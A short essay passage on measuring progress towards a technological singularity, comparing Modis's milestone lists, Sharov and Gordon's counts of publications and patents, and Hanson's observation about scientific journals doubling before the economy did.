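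Modis averaged the opinions of thirteen sources for his original list, but he alone judged that nothing since 1995 qualifies. Someone else might include smartphones, gene editing or language models. They might also count modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as several milestones, where Modis counts them as one. Because he scores milestones by the gaps between them, each of these decisions changes the curve. A panel could agree on the rules before the next candidates appear, but its members would still need years to learn which inventions had lasting effects.

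Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, prefer measures that require less judgement. They reject forecasts of a singularity based on a single technology, such as computer speed, because investment shifts to whatever currently limits progress. For civilisation as a whole, they use the number of scientific publications, which doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and of patents, which doubles about every 25 years. They see steady exponential growth in both and no sign of an approaching singularity.

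Their warning about single technologies is sound, but their example is outdated. They wrote that computation had become a cheap commodity and was no longer the key factor in most uses, but by 2026 OpenAI seems to have been short of chips for its experiments. Publications are also a weak measure of discovery once AI can write papers, for the same reason that lines of code are a weak measure of useful software.

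In Hanson's history, a narrow measure once anticipated growth better than a broad one. Around 1750, world output took about a century to double, but the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years, the pace that the whole economy later reached. Someone who relied on the journal count would have anticipated modern growth two centuries early. But Hanson chose the journals in hindsight, and he regards the match as only weak evidence that science drove the change.
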